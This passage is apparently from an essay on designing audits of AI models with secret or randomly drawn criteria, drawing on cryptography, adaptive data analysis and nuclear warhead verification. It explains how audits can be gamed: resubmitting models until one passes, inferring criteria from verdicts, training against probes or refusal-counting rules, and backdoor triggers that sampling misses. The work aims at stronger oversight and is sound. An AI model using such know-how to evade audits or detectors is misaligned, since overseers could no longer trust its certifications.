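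To prevent this, the auditor can prove that its criterion belongs to an agreed class. The simplest way is to make everything public except the 100 requests. The circuit or enclave software then fixes the rule for counting refusals and the threshold of 95, so the auditor can't replace them with a measurement of how well the model predicts a manuscript. A malicious auditor could still choose unusual requests, but it would only learn whether the model refuses enough of them, which any customer could find out if the model is already on the market.

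Criteria based on activations are riskier, because the auditor chooses the probe's weights and can look for information that never appears in a reply. The owner could require a third party to inspect and sign each probe. The auditor would then prove that it used one of the signed probes, without showing the owner which one.

The owner can also limit the number of verdicts. Twenty verdicts can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify which one of a million documents the owner used for training. The limit should cover all auditors who might share what they learn, and it should count audits that stop early, since these can also reveal something.

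Finally, the auditor can commit to the criterion before the audit and promise to disclose it after a fixed time by opening the commitment. The delay gives an honest auditor time to replace its requests. Disclosure would expose a dishonest auditor but can't undo a leak, so it deters dishonesty only if the owner can impose a penalty. If the requests are too dangerous or valuable to disclose, the auditor can open the commitment to a court or arbitrator instead.

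### When one side stops early

In two-party protocols, one side usually learns the verdict first and can conceal it by stopping before the other side learns it. An owner that sees a "fail" first can break the connection and blame a technical fault, and an auditor that sees a "pass" first can hide it if it dislikes the company. No protocol can eliminate this problem in general. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't even toss a fair coin over a network if either of them may stop early.

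Whether the audit stops can also reveal a secret. Suppose the auditor garbles the circuit and wants to learn one bit of the weights. During the oblivious transfer, it offers the correct label for 1 but a useless string for 0. If the bit is 1, the owner notices nothing and the audit finishes. If the bit is 0, the owner can't decrypt the next gate and has to stop. The auditor learns the bit either way, and can repeat the attack after each apparent fault.

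The protocol of Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Orlandi blocks this attack by ordering its steps carefully. The owner always commits to something, even if the evaluation failed, and then uses the revealed seed to check every label the auditor offered. If the auditor cheated, the owner stops regardless of the bit's value, so stopping reveals nothing about it. Protocols that keep the criterion secret need other ways to check the labels, such as further zero-knowledge proofs.

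To deter concealment, the parties can announce each audit in a public log before it starts and post their signed messages there by fixed deadlines. Outsiders can then see which party stopped. If the owner stopped, the log records the audit as a failure. If the auditor stopped, the owner can demand a new audit, which counts towards the limit on verdicts.

An enclave doesn't solve the problem by itself, because whoever runs the machine can switch it off or block its messages. *Attestable Audits* excludes attacks that block communication. If the owner runs the machine, the enclave should encrypt the verdict for both the auditor and an independent third party, and send a message of the same length at the same time whether the model passed or failed. The owner would then have to decide whether to block the message before knowing the verdict, and the auditor couldn't hide the verdict afterwards.

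## How much do the results of secret checks give away?

Two-party computation, encryption and enclaves can hide a criterion from the model's owner during an audit, but the owner usually learns the verdict. Even if the cryptography works perfectly and the owner sees only "pass" or "fail", an owner who submits one model after another can gather information about the criterion from the verdicts. The owner may also end up with a model that passes, even if the owner has learned nothing about the criterion.

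### Counting the verdicts

Suppose the owner knows that the auditor is using one of 1,024 possible criteria. Each verdict has two possible values, so nine verdicts can form at most 2⁹ = 512 different sequences. At least two criteria must therefore lead to the same sequence, even if the owner chooses each submission based on the earlier verdicts. In the worst case, the owner needs at least ten verdicts to identify the criterion, or at least log₂ N verdicts for N possible criteria.

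Ten verdicts are enough to identify the secret criterion among 1,024 candidates if the owner can halve the list each time. For example, the criterion might fail any model that makes t or more mistakes on 1,024 public questions, where only t, a number from 1 to 1,024, is secret. The owner first submits a model that makes 512 mistakes. If it passes, t is above 512, and if it fails, t is 512 or below. Either way, half of the candidates remain, and after ten such steps only one is left.

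This works because the candidates have a natural order. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) points out that in general there may be no question that splits the remaining candidates in half. A combination lock with 1,024 settings is the extreme case, since each failed try rules out only one setting. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) proves that finding a single secret item can take 1,023 questions. In the proof, an opponent keeps answering "no" so that each question removes at most one candidate.

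Whether an audit resembles the threshold or the lock depends partly on which models the owner may submit. If the auditor accepts only finished models intended for release, the owner has little freedom to design submissions that split the list evenly. But the owner may not need the exact criterion, because a guess that agrees with it on nearly every model is often good enough and can take far fewer answers to find. For the lock, the guess that no setting opens it is correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 settings before the owner has received any answers.

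More detailed answers lower the bound. If the auditor reports how many of 100 requests the model refused, each answer has 101 possible values, so there are 10,201 possible sequences of two answers. Counting alone then no longer rules out the owner identifying the criterion after two audits. Even adding a third outcome to "pass" and "fail", for audits that break off, reduces the minimum from ten answers to seven.

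An auditor can give away the most by explaining its results. Angluin also studies a learner that proposes a complete rule and, if the rule is wrong, receives an example on which it fails. A learner that may propose any rule can propose the majority vote of the remaining candidates. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so ten proposals are enough to identify the right one among 1,024. For the lock, the majority vote is "no setting opens it", and the only possible counterexample is the secret setting. An auditor that justifies a "fail" by showing the owner the request that caused it gives away that request in the same way.

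### A verifier that leaks its key

The same problem arises in designated-verifier proofs, which only the holder of a secret key can check. A trusted party generates public parameters for the prover and a matching key for the verifier. A dishonest prover can learn about the key by watching which proofs the verifier accepts. *Reusable designated verifier NIZKs for all NP from CDH* (2022) distinguishes one-time schemes, which guarantee soundness for a single proof, from reusable ones, which stay sound when the verifier checks many proofs with the same key.

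In a simplified one-time scheme, the verifier's key contains 100 secret bits, one for each round of a challenge-and-response game. In each round, the prover encrypts a response to challenge 0 and a response to challenge 1, and the verifier can open only the one that its secret bit selects. If the statement is false, the prover can prepare at most one good response per round. To be accepted, it must guess all 100 bits correctly, and the chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

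Now suppose the prover takes a true statement, for which it can prepare all 200 good responses, and deliberately spoils the response to challenge 0 in one round. If the verifier accepts the proof, the verifier's bit for that round is 1. If it rejects the proof, the bit is 0. After 100 such proofs, one for each round, the prover knows the whole key and can get any statement accepted, even a false one. This is called the verifier rejection problem. The attack reaches the counting bound because the prover can test each of the 100 bits separately.

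*New Constructions of Reusable Designated-Verifier NIZKs* (Lombardi, Quach and colleagues, 2019) is one of several papers that present schemes that withstand such provers. One approach is to calculate the challenge bits from the statement, using a secret key and a function whose outputs look random to anyone without that key. Every statement then has its own 100 bits. A prover can still discover the bits for a true statement by spoiling responses, but they don't help it forge a proof of a false one. For a false statement, it can't prepare two good responses in any round, so practically every attempt fails and it learns nothing from the rejections. The scheme must also handle malformed encryptions, because the verifier's reaction to those could depend on its key in other ways.

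An auditor could imitate this by using a secret key to draw fresh requests for each committed model. The verdict on one model would then give the owner little information about the requests for the next. But the comparison is imperfect because all the requests have to measure the same property, so an owner who compares the models that passed with those that failed can still learn what the auditor is looking for. An unsuitable model can also have a substantial chance of passing by luck, whereas a false statement has a negligible chance of being accepted.

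The deeper difference is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on the verifier's key, while an audit's verdict has to depend on the criterion. A well-designed proof scheme can therefore make its decisions predictable to the prover, and a decision the prover could have predicted carries no information. But if the owner could always predict an audit's verdict without knowing the criterion, the audit would not need a secret criterion.

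### Passing without learning the criterion

Suppose an owner has 100 unsuitable models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the secret check. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99.4%. The owner can release that model with a valid proof that it passed. Encrypting the criterion doesn't prevent this, because the owner doesn't need to know anything about the criterion.

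A false pass rate of this size is realistic for the audit of 100 dangerous requests. If a model refuses 90% of the requests in a large collection and the auditor draws 100 at random, the model has about a 6% chance of refusing at least 95. One owner's models share data and training methods and tend to fail on the same requests, so 100 models give the owner fewer than 100 independent chances to pass. Small differences between versions can still push one over the threshold.

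How strong the evidence from a pass is depends on how the owner arrived at the model. The Alignment Forum essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares two ways of using a test. In its example, a developer has a list of training methods, and 90% of the time a method produces a misaligned model, one that doesn't pursue its developers' intended goals. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

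If 10 of 100 models are aligned, and 9 of those pass the test along with 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% without the test. This applies if the developer tests only finished models, discards those that fail and starts again with another method. If the developer instead makes passing the test a training objective, the chance would stay at about 10%, by the essay's estimate. The estimate rests on the assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so training would tend to change the model just enough to pass. The essay presents this as a judgement about training, not a mathematical result.

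The essay concedes that real development lies somewhere between these cases. Developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, even if they never train on the test directly. The benefit of selection also depends on how many models are aligned to begin with. If 1% are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass as the rest, selecting a model that passes raises the probability that it is aligned to only about 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should use some measures in training and hold others in reserve, because the ones held in reserve determine how well developers can measure alignment afterwards.

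In the essay's example, the number of attempts makes no difference, because each new model has the same independent 10% chance of being aligned. A reader objected that the chances are probably correlated, meaning that either many of a developer's ideas work or almost none do. In that case, a limit on attempts becomes valuable. Suppose half of all owners always produce suitable models, each with a 95% chance of passing, while the other half can produce only unsuitable models, each with a 5% chance of passing.

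| Attempts allowed | Chance that an owner of unsuitable models gets a pass | Chance that a passing model is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 88% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50% |

With 100 attempts, almost every owner gets a pass, so the certificate no longer distinguishes the two groups. Limiting owners to three attempts preserves most of the certificate's value and still lets them correct a mistake. The auditor needs to count attempts made by the same company under other names, and audits of slightly altered copies, toward the same limit.

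### Paying for answers with a longer test

An auditor can make each test harder to pass by luck instead of refusing further attempts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the counting bound to limit the probability of a misleading result. Suppose that for any model fixed in advance, a randomly drawn test set gives a misleading result with probability at most β. If the owner chooses the model after seeing answers that could have formed at most H different sequences, the probability is at most H × β. Each sequence leads the owner to one model, so there are at most H possible models, and their probabilities of a misleading result add up to at most H × β.

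If a misleading result is a score more than α too high on n items, β is Hoeffding's bound, e^(−2nα²). To keep the overall probability below δ, the auditor needs

n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2α²).

With α = 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, the auditor needs about 600 items for a single use. After ten unrestricted pass-or-fail answers, H is 1,024 and the auditor needs about 2,000 items. Each further answer doubles H, which requires about 139 more items.

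An owner who wants only one certificate and stops at the first pass learns much less. Whenever it makes another attempt, all its earlier attempts must have failed, so the verdicts don't help it choose what to submit next. It could have listed all its submissions in advance. The auditor therefore has to allow only for the number of attempts. For 100 attempts, H is 100 and about 1,520 items are enough, compared with about 14,500 for 100 unrestricted answers.

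Dwork and colleagues generalise this in an algorithm called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about a secret test set until it reaches a limit on either the total number of questions or the number of "yes" answers. With 100 questions and at most two "yes" answers, there are no more than 5,051 possible sequences of answers, and about 2,300 items are enough. Rare answers are informative, so limiting their number keeps the total leakage small even when there are many questions. If questions can have more than two possible answers, the number of sequences rises.

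These guarantees hold whatever strategy the owner uses, even one that learns part of the criterion, but they cover only the collection the auditor draws the items from.

### Reusing a secret test set

Statisticians study this problem because researchers routinely use the same data many times. They train a model on one part and reserve another, the holdout set, for testing. The test is reliable as long as the model doesn't depend on the holdout set, but each result may influence the researchers' next choice. Questions chosen based on earlier answers are called adaptive.

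An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows how large the resulting error can be. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random numbers and one of two labels chosen at random with equal probability. No method can predict such labels with better than 50% accuracy. They used half of the points for training and half as the holdout set, and kept only the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves. They then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set. Each of the 500 correlations was a small accident of the sample, and the classifier added them together.

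Their remedy, called Thresholdout, compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, and the researcher learns only that the holdout result is close to it. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment, the accuracy Thresholdout reported was within about 4 percentage points of the truth. When the researchers made 20 of the numbers informative, the procedure still found a good classifier.

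The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one item in the holdout set changes the probability of each possible answer only slightly. The answers therefore can't reveal much about the chance features of the sample. The number of questions the holdout set can support then grows exponentially with its size, provided that the two results diverge on fewer questions than roughly the square of that size.

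An auditor could apply this idea by publishing a practice set and keeping a second set secret. An owner whose model did equally well on both would learn only that fact. But a dishonest auditor could choose noise that favours one company, so the auditor would have to prove that it drew the noise correctly. The owner and auditor would also have to accept that some models near the threshold get the wrong verdict.

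*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit predictions for a secret set of labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. If the margin is 1 point and a team's best score is 80, a submission that scores 80.6 leaves the display at 80, while one that scores 81.7 raises it to 82. Scores run from 0 to 100, so the display can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits the number of different score sequences the team could see, and therefore how much the scores can reveal about the secret labels.

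In a simulated attack on the leaderboard, the method usually used by the competition company Kaggle quickly lost accuracy as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. But on submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two methods gave rankings with no statistically significant differences, because the participants had overfitted very little. The worst case therefore does not predict well what ordinary competitors do, though an owner with a lot of money at stake may try harder than they do.

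The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

### How many questions can n items support?

The answer depends on what the auditor reports. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, consider questions about an average over a population, such as "What share of all dangerous requests does this model refuse?" The auditor answers k questions from a sample of n items and wants every answer to be within α of the truth. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the sample needs to have the following size:

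- If the owner fixes all the questions in advance, n must be about log k / α².
- If the questions are adaptive and the auditor reports exact averages, n must be about k / α².
- If the questions are adaptive and the auditor adds suitable noise, n must be about √k / α².

For an error of α, n items support about α²n adaptive questions with exact answers, or about α⁴n² with noisy ones. With 10,000 items and an error of 5 percentage points, that is about 25 questions with exact answers and 625 with noisy ones. The next table shows how the error grows with the number of questions for the same 10,000 items. The Ladder's column uses a different formula, (log k / n)^(1/3), and applies only to the best score so far. The formulas omit constants, so the figures illustrate rates of growth and are not guarantees for a real test.

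| Questions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact averages | Adaptive, noisy averages | The Ladder, best score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 3% | No useful bound | 10% | 10% |
| 100 million | 4% | No useful bound | No useful bound | 12% |

The noisy method stops being useful at about n² questions, here 100 million, and there are strong reasons to think that no practical method can do much better. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that number to about n². Both results assume only that one-way functions exist, as does the general construction of zero-knowledge proofs.

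The proof uses a technique developed for tracing pirated films. A distributor gives each customer a copy with slightly different watermarks, so that it can trace an illegal copy to the customers who made it. In the proof, the possible test items correspond to the customers, and each question contains a different watermark for every item. Encryption lets the algorithm read only the watermarks of items in its own sample, so its answers must depend on those watermarks. After about n² answers, the questioner can work out almost the entire sample and then ask a question on which that sample is misleading.

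When the criterion is secret, this intermediate step matters at least as much as the false answer at the end. Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient algorithm that answers so many questions accurately must reveal essentially all of its data, which in an audit would be the secret requests. However, the theorem assumes that the questioner knows the population and can ask anything, while the owner in an audit can only submit models. It also requires an accurate answer to every question. The theorem doesn't apply to the Ladder because the Ladder reports only significant improvements, and a pass-or-fail audit reports even less.

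Algorithms with unlimited computing time can do better. The founding work on the subject, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), includes a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive questions but takes exponential time. Steinke and Ullman also show that unlimited computing time doesn't help once each item contains on the order of n² bits of data.

### When the checked system runs the test

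All these limits require someone to count the answers, which is impossible if the checked system has its own copy of the test. For example, a developer might want an AI agent to check itself on a customer's computer, with no connection to the auditor. The agent could then run the test any number of times and read the test's code. To keep the criterion secret, the auditor would have to obfuscate the test, which means scrambling its code so that it still works but nobody can understand it.

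*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) examines the strongest form of this idea, a "virtual black box". Someone who has the obfuscated code should be able to efficiently work out only what they could also learn by submitting inputs to the program on a remote server and seeing the outputs. The paper proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

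Their counterexample uses two programs, C and D. C contains two long secret numbers, a and b, and returns b if its input is a and 0 otherwise. D takes a program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has the code of both programs can give C to D as input and get 1, however well an obfuscator has scrambled the code. Someone who can only query the programs remotely has no code for C to submit. They would have to guess a to get anything but 0 from C, so they can't even distinguish C from a program that always returns 0. Having the code therefore lets someone learn a fact that they couldn't learn from the outputs alone. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

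This program is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular audit criterion is impossible to hide. A more ordinary obstacle is that many criteria can be worked out from their outputs. If the only secret is a threshold from 0 to 100, seven well-chosen runs are enough to find it. If the test reports the score of a probe that computes a weighted sum of 5,000 activations, its outputs on 5,000 suitable inputs determine all the weights. Anyone with a working copy of such a function can reconstruct it. These functions satisfy the definition of a virtual black box even without scrambling, because the plain code contains nothing that can't be learned from the outputs.

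The functions that cryptographers can hide resemble the combination lock. A login program that accepts a single password can store a hash of it instead of the password itself. Anyone can read the hash, but if the password is long and random, nobody can find an input that the program accepts. In 2017, researchers extended this to programs that carry out a secret calculation and accept only if the result equals a long, unpredictable secret value. If someone doesn't know the secret, the program rejects everything they try. The number of possibilities has to be enormous, because a person with their own copy of the program could try 1,024 settings in a moment.

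Some checks fit this pattern, such as a program that tests whether a text exactly matches an entry on a secret list whose entries are too unpredictable to guess. The check "refuses at least 95 of these 100 requests" doesn't fit, because both passes and failures are common among ordinary models, so each result reveals information. Obfuscating the code, however well, also doesn't hide the requests from the model, which still has to read them.

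Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, it requires only that nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, though their construction is far from practical. This kind of obfuscation would hide how the auditor had written the criterion, but the system could still run the program any number of times and learn whatever the outputs reveal.

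## Must a check be secret, or only unpredictable?

A secret criterion leaks with use, and hiding it from the owner requires slow cryptography, trusted hardware or a copy of the weights. Many audits can avoid these problems. An owner who knows a test in advance can prepare for it, but an auditor can prevent that by publishing the rules, having the owner commit to the model, and only then drawing the test at random. Nobody has to keep the test secret beforehand, because it doesn't exist until the owner can no longer change the model.

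### Commit first, then draw

Suppose the auditor publishes a million dangerous requests, the rule for counting refusals and the threshold of 95 out of 100. The audit then has four steps:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. A public source of randomness produces a number that nobody could have predicted.
3. A published formula turns this number into a list of 100 requests.
4. The owner runs the committed model on the list and proves the result.

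If the model mishandles 10% of the million requests, it will probably fail on about 10 of the 100. An owner who knew the list before committing could train the model on just those 10, but one who has to commit first would need to fix all 100,000 failures, because any of them might be picked. Publishing the collection lets the owner train on all of it, but that is harmless if the auditor's goal is good behaviour on the whole collection.

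The random number has to come from a source the owner doesn't control. If a hash of the commitment picked the requests, the owner could keep changing the random digits in the commitment until it got a favourable list. A model that refuses 90% of the collection has about a 6% chance of passing this audit, so this would take about 17 attempts on average. A hash can replace the verifier in a proof only because each attempt to cheat there has almost no chance of succeeding.

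### Private and public coins

Complexity theorists have studied whether a verifier gains anything by hiding its random choices. They call the choices private coins if the verifier keeps them to itself, and public coins if it announces them as it makes them. The colouring game uses public coins, since the verifier names the edge it picks. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that the two kinds are equally powerful, in that any claim that has an interactive proof with private coins also has one with public coins.

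Arnon and Rothblum, in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021), explain the conversion with a puzzle about two graphs. The prover claims that the graphs differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. In the private-coin proof, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same graph with different labels, the prover can only guess, and is wrong half the time. The verifier has to hide its choice here because a prover who saw it could repeat it.

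The public version counts the shuffled graphs that the verifier could have sent. Suppose each graph has six points and no symmetries, so that it has 6! = 720 relabelled versions. If the graphs differ, there are 1,440 possible messages, and if they are the same, there are only 720. The prover therefore has to show that the set is large:

1. The verifier openly picks a random hash function with 4,096 possible values, and one of those values as a target.
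2. The prover looks for a relabelled version of either graph that hashes to the target, and sends it along with the relabelling.
3. The verifier checks the relabelling and the hash.

The prover has at least a 29% chance of hitting the target if there are 1,440 candidates, and at most an 18% chance if there are 720. After a thousand rounds, the share of hits almost certainly shows which case is true. The prover sees every choice the verifier makes but can't exploit it, because the graphs are part of the statement and the prover can't add members to the set. As in the audit, the object is fixed before the random challenge is chosen.

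The theorem doesn't guarantee that the public version is practical to run. For graphs with 30 points, ordinary software can tell which graph a shuffled copy came from, but finding a copy with the right hash could require searching more than 10³² candidates. Arnon and Rothblum report an earlier result by Vadhan that, if one-way functions exist, some protocols have no general conversion that keeps the prover efficient. They extend this result to proofs designed for provers with realistic computing power, such as an owner.

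Other settings also fall outside the theorem. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* shows that if the verifier has only a small, fixed amount of memory, even a few private coins considerably enlarge the set of claims it can check. Public coins can also conflict with keeping the prover's information secret. *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2010) recounts Goldreich and Krawczyk's result on public-coin protocols with a fixed number of rounds. If the simulator treats the verifier's program as a black box, such protocols can be zero-knowledge only for problems the verifier could solve efficiently alone. The colouring game avoids this limit by using many rounds.

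For audits of AI systems, the theorem's most important limit is that it only converts one proof into another, so there has to be a proof to start with. Nobody has a procedure, with private or public coins, that reliably separates models that will deceive their users from models that won't. The theorem also concerns only the verifier's random choices. A probe that took an auditor months to develop is part of the verifier's program, and the definition of soundness assumes that a cheating prover may know that program. So the theorem doesn't show whether an imperfect test would work better if the model's owner had never seen it.

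### What random samples find

Suppose the model misbehaves on a share s of the requests in the collection. One random request misses the fault with probability 1 − s, and k independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

To have probability c of finding a failure, the auditor needs k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − s) requests, rounded up. For small s and c = 0.99, this is about 4.6/s.

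| Share of requests that cause a failure | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

The formula doesn't depend on the collection's size, so a sample of 459 requests works as well for a billion requests as for a million. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 459 short replies in about an hour and a quarter, but would need about 16 months to prove 4.6 million.

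Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread faults, such as a cheaper model substituted for the promised one, or a general willingness to help with dangerous requests. Sampled inference proofs rely on the same arithmetic. Random checks usually miss rare faults, which can still matter. In a service that handles 10 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 10 times a day, and an attacker who knows which request triggers it can cause it every time. If the model misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase that appears nowhere in the collection, s is zero and no number of samples will find the fault.

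An auditor who knows where failures are concentrated can test fewer requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 causes a failure, and all of these requests are about a subject that makes up 1% of the collection. For a 99% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to sample about 46,000 requests from the whole collection, but only 459 from that subject, where 1% of requests cause failures. The auditor can publish this sampling plan too, as long as the individual requests remain unpredictable.

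The table applies equally to a secret test if the auditor chose the test's requests at random from the same collection. Secrecy stops the owner from preparing for particular requests, but it doesn't make a small sample more likely to reveal rare faults.

### How to compare warheads without looking at them

Warhead inspection is a physical example of a check with public rules and a late random choice. A treaty limiting nuclear warheads might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner, the host, must not reveal the design. Earlier proposals used an information barrier, an electronic device that takes the sensitive measurements but displays only a green or red light. The host could tamper with the device so that a fake passes, and the inspector could use it to spy.

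*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the sensitive measurements. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* traces it to a game in which a host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without revealing them. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. The host could have chosen a bucket number that brought the total to 100 for any number in the cups, so the inspector learns only that the cups match.

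If the cups hold 37 and 30 marbles, the host can put 63 and 70 in the buckets and hope the inspector pairs them so that both totals are 100. Half the time, the inspector chooses the other pairing and counts 107 and 93.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. A beam passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place. Dense parts of the object stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts form an image of the inside. The inspection avoids producing that image as follows:

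1. Both sides agree on the total that each detector should show, say 1,200 bubbles.
2. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. Where the warhead should let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the detector starts with about 500.
3. The inspector randomly decides which preloaded array to use with the object under inspection and which to use with a reference warhead.
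4. Both objects go in front of the beam, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If the objects match and the host has been honest, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, as if nothing had been in the beam. The random variation reveals nothing either, because the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count whose spread depends only on the total. The inspector could have generated the same numbers without measuring anything, as a simulator does in the definition of zero knowledge.

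A host with one fake has a 50% chance of getting the convenient pairing in each round, so the sampling formula applies with s = ½. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. The exact value after five rounds is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%, if the measurements are reliable.

In 2016, researchers tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They placed seven detectors in a row behind the cubes and added up 10 exposures, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. When the object matched the reference, the counts varied about as much as chance alone would produce. Three of the four fakes, made by reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one, caused deviations that chance would almost never produce. The fourth, which replaced one steel cube with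 aluminium, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a deviation of that size about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would need longer exposures or more rounds to be sure. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one beam energy and one viewing angle. A real inspection would use several angles and energies, which the inspector would choose after the host had prepared the preloads.

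A review by Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, singles out the inspector's delayed choice as one of the most important parts of the design. It gives the inspector confidence even though the host keeps control of the equipment and the data. The reviewers also identify several weaknesses:

- The test shows only that the objects are alike. If every one of them, including the reference, were an empty container, they would all pass. The inspectors need a reference they trust, such as a warhead taken from a deployed missile, and have to keep track of it between inspections.
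- Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can't repeat the test hundreds of times as a computer would.
- A failed test reveals part of the preload, and with it part of the design. This deters cheating, but a slight misalignment can have the same effect on an honest host. Small errors can also add up over many inspections that all end in a pass.

Audits of models have a similar reference problem. A proof can show that a company is serving the model an auditor examined, but it gives no more assurance about that model than the examination did.

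### When knowing the test defeats it

The warhead test can be public because it checks what the inspector cares about, which is whether the warhead matches the reference. Other tests measure something that only accompanies the property the inspector cares about. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) criticises inspections that check a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Once the two sides agree on the thresholds, the host knows exactly how much material it can remove without detection.

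Many tests of language models resemble the attribute list. If the published rule counts any reply that begins with an apology as a refusal, an owner can train the model to apologise and then help anyway. Choosing requests at random doesn't prevent this, because the trick works on all million of them. A probe has the same weakness, since an owner who knows its weights can train the model to keep the score low without changing what the model does. Secrecy is valuable in these cases, and also when the requests are dangerous to publish or when an expert has found a few revealing questions that would be hard to replace.

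The opposing tradition in cryptography goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a compromised system takes years. Outsiders can also look for mistakes in a published design. In a commit-then-draw audit, the random number serves as the key, and every audit gets a new one. A secret criterion is more like a secret cipher machine, because the auditor may have nothing to replace it with if it leaks. While it stays secret, few people can check whether it measures the right thing.

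Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to build systems that withstand scrutiny. Modern ciphers do, as far as anyone knows, but publishing a weak test for deception wouldn't make it strong.

### How hiding a rule can backfire

Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies firms that classify people who can change their own data with some effort or expense, as when a bank assesses loan applicants. It compares a bank that publishes its rule with one that keeps the same rule secret, so applicants must guess it from the results of people they know.

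Suppose applicants with a true score of 50 or more will repay their loans and the rest won't. Anyone can raise their score, but raising it by more than 20 points takes more effort than the loan is worth. A bank that expects this sets the bar at 70. If the bar is public, everyone with a true score of at least 50 reaches 70 and gets a loan. Everyone below 50 would need more than 20 extra points and gives up, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and no one else.

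If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 65, those with scores from 45 to 65 raise them to exactly 65, and those between 65 and 70 see no reason to raise theirs. The bank rejects them all, including every good applicant between 50 and 70. If a third of all applicants are in that range, a misjudgement of 5 points raises the bank's error rate from zero to a third. A guess that is 5 points too high causes fewer errors. If applicants believe the bar is 75, only those from 50 to 55 wrongly give up.

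Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the error rate the price of opacity. They prove that it is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the open rule's error rate. Each change either corrects a wrong result or makes a right one wrong. Secrecy can correct only the open rule's errors, which in this case account for fewer than half of the changes, so it must add more errors than it removes.

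In another test, on 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from. With 4,096 examples each, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the creditworthy ones missed out on loans they would have received under an open rule. People with few connections on the platform suffered most, because they had the fewest results to learn from.

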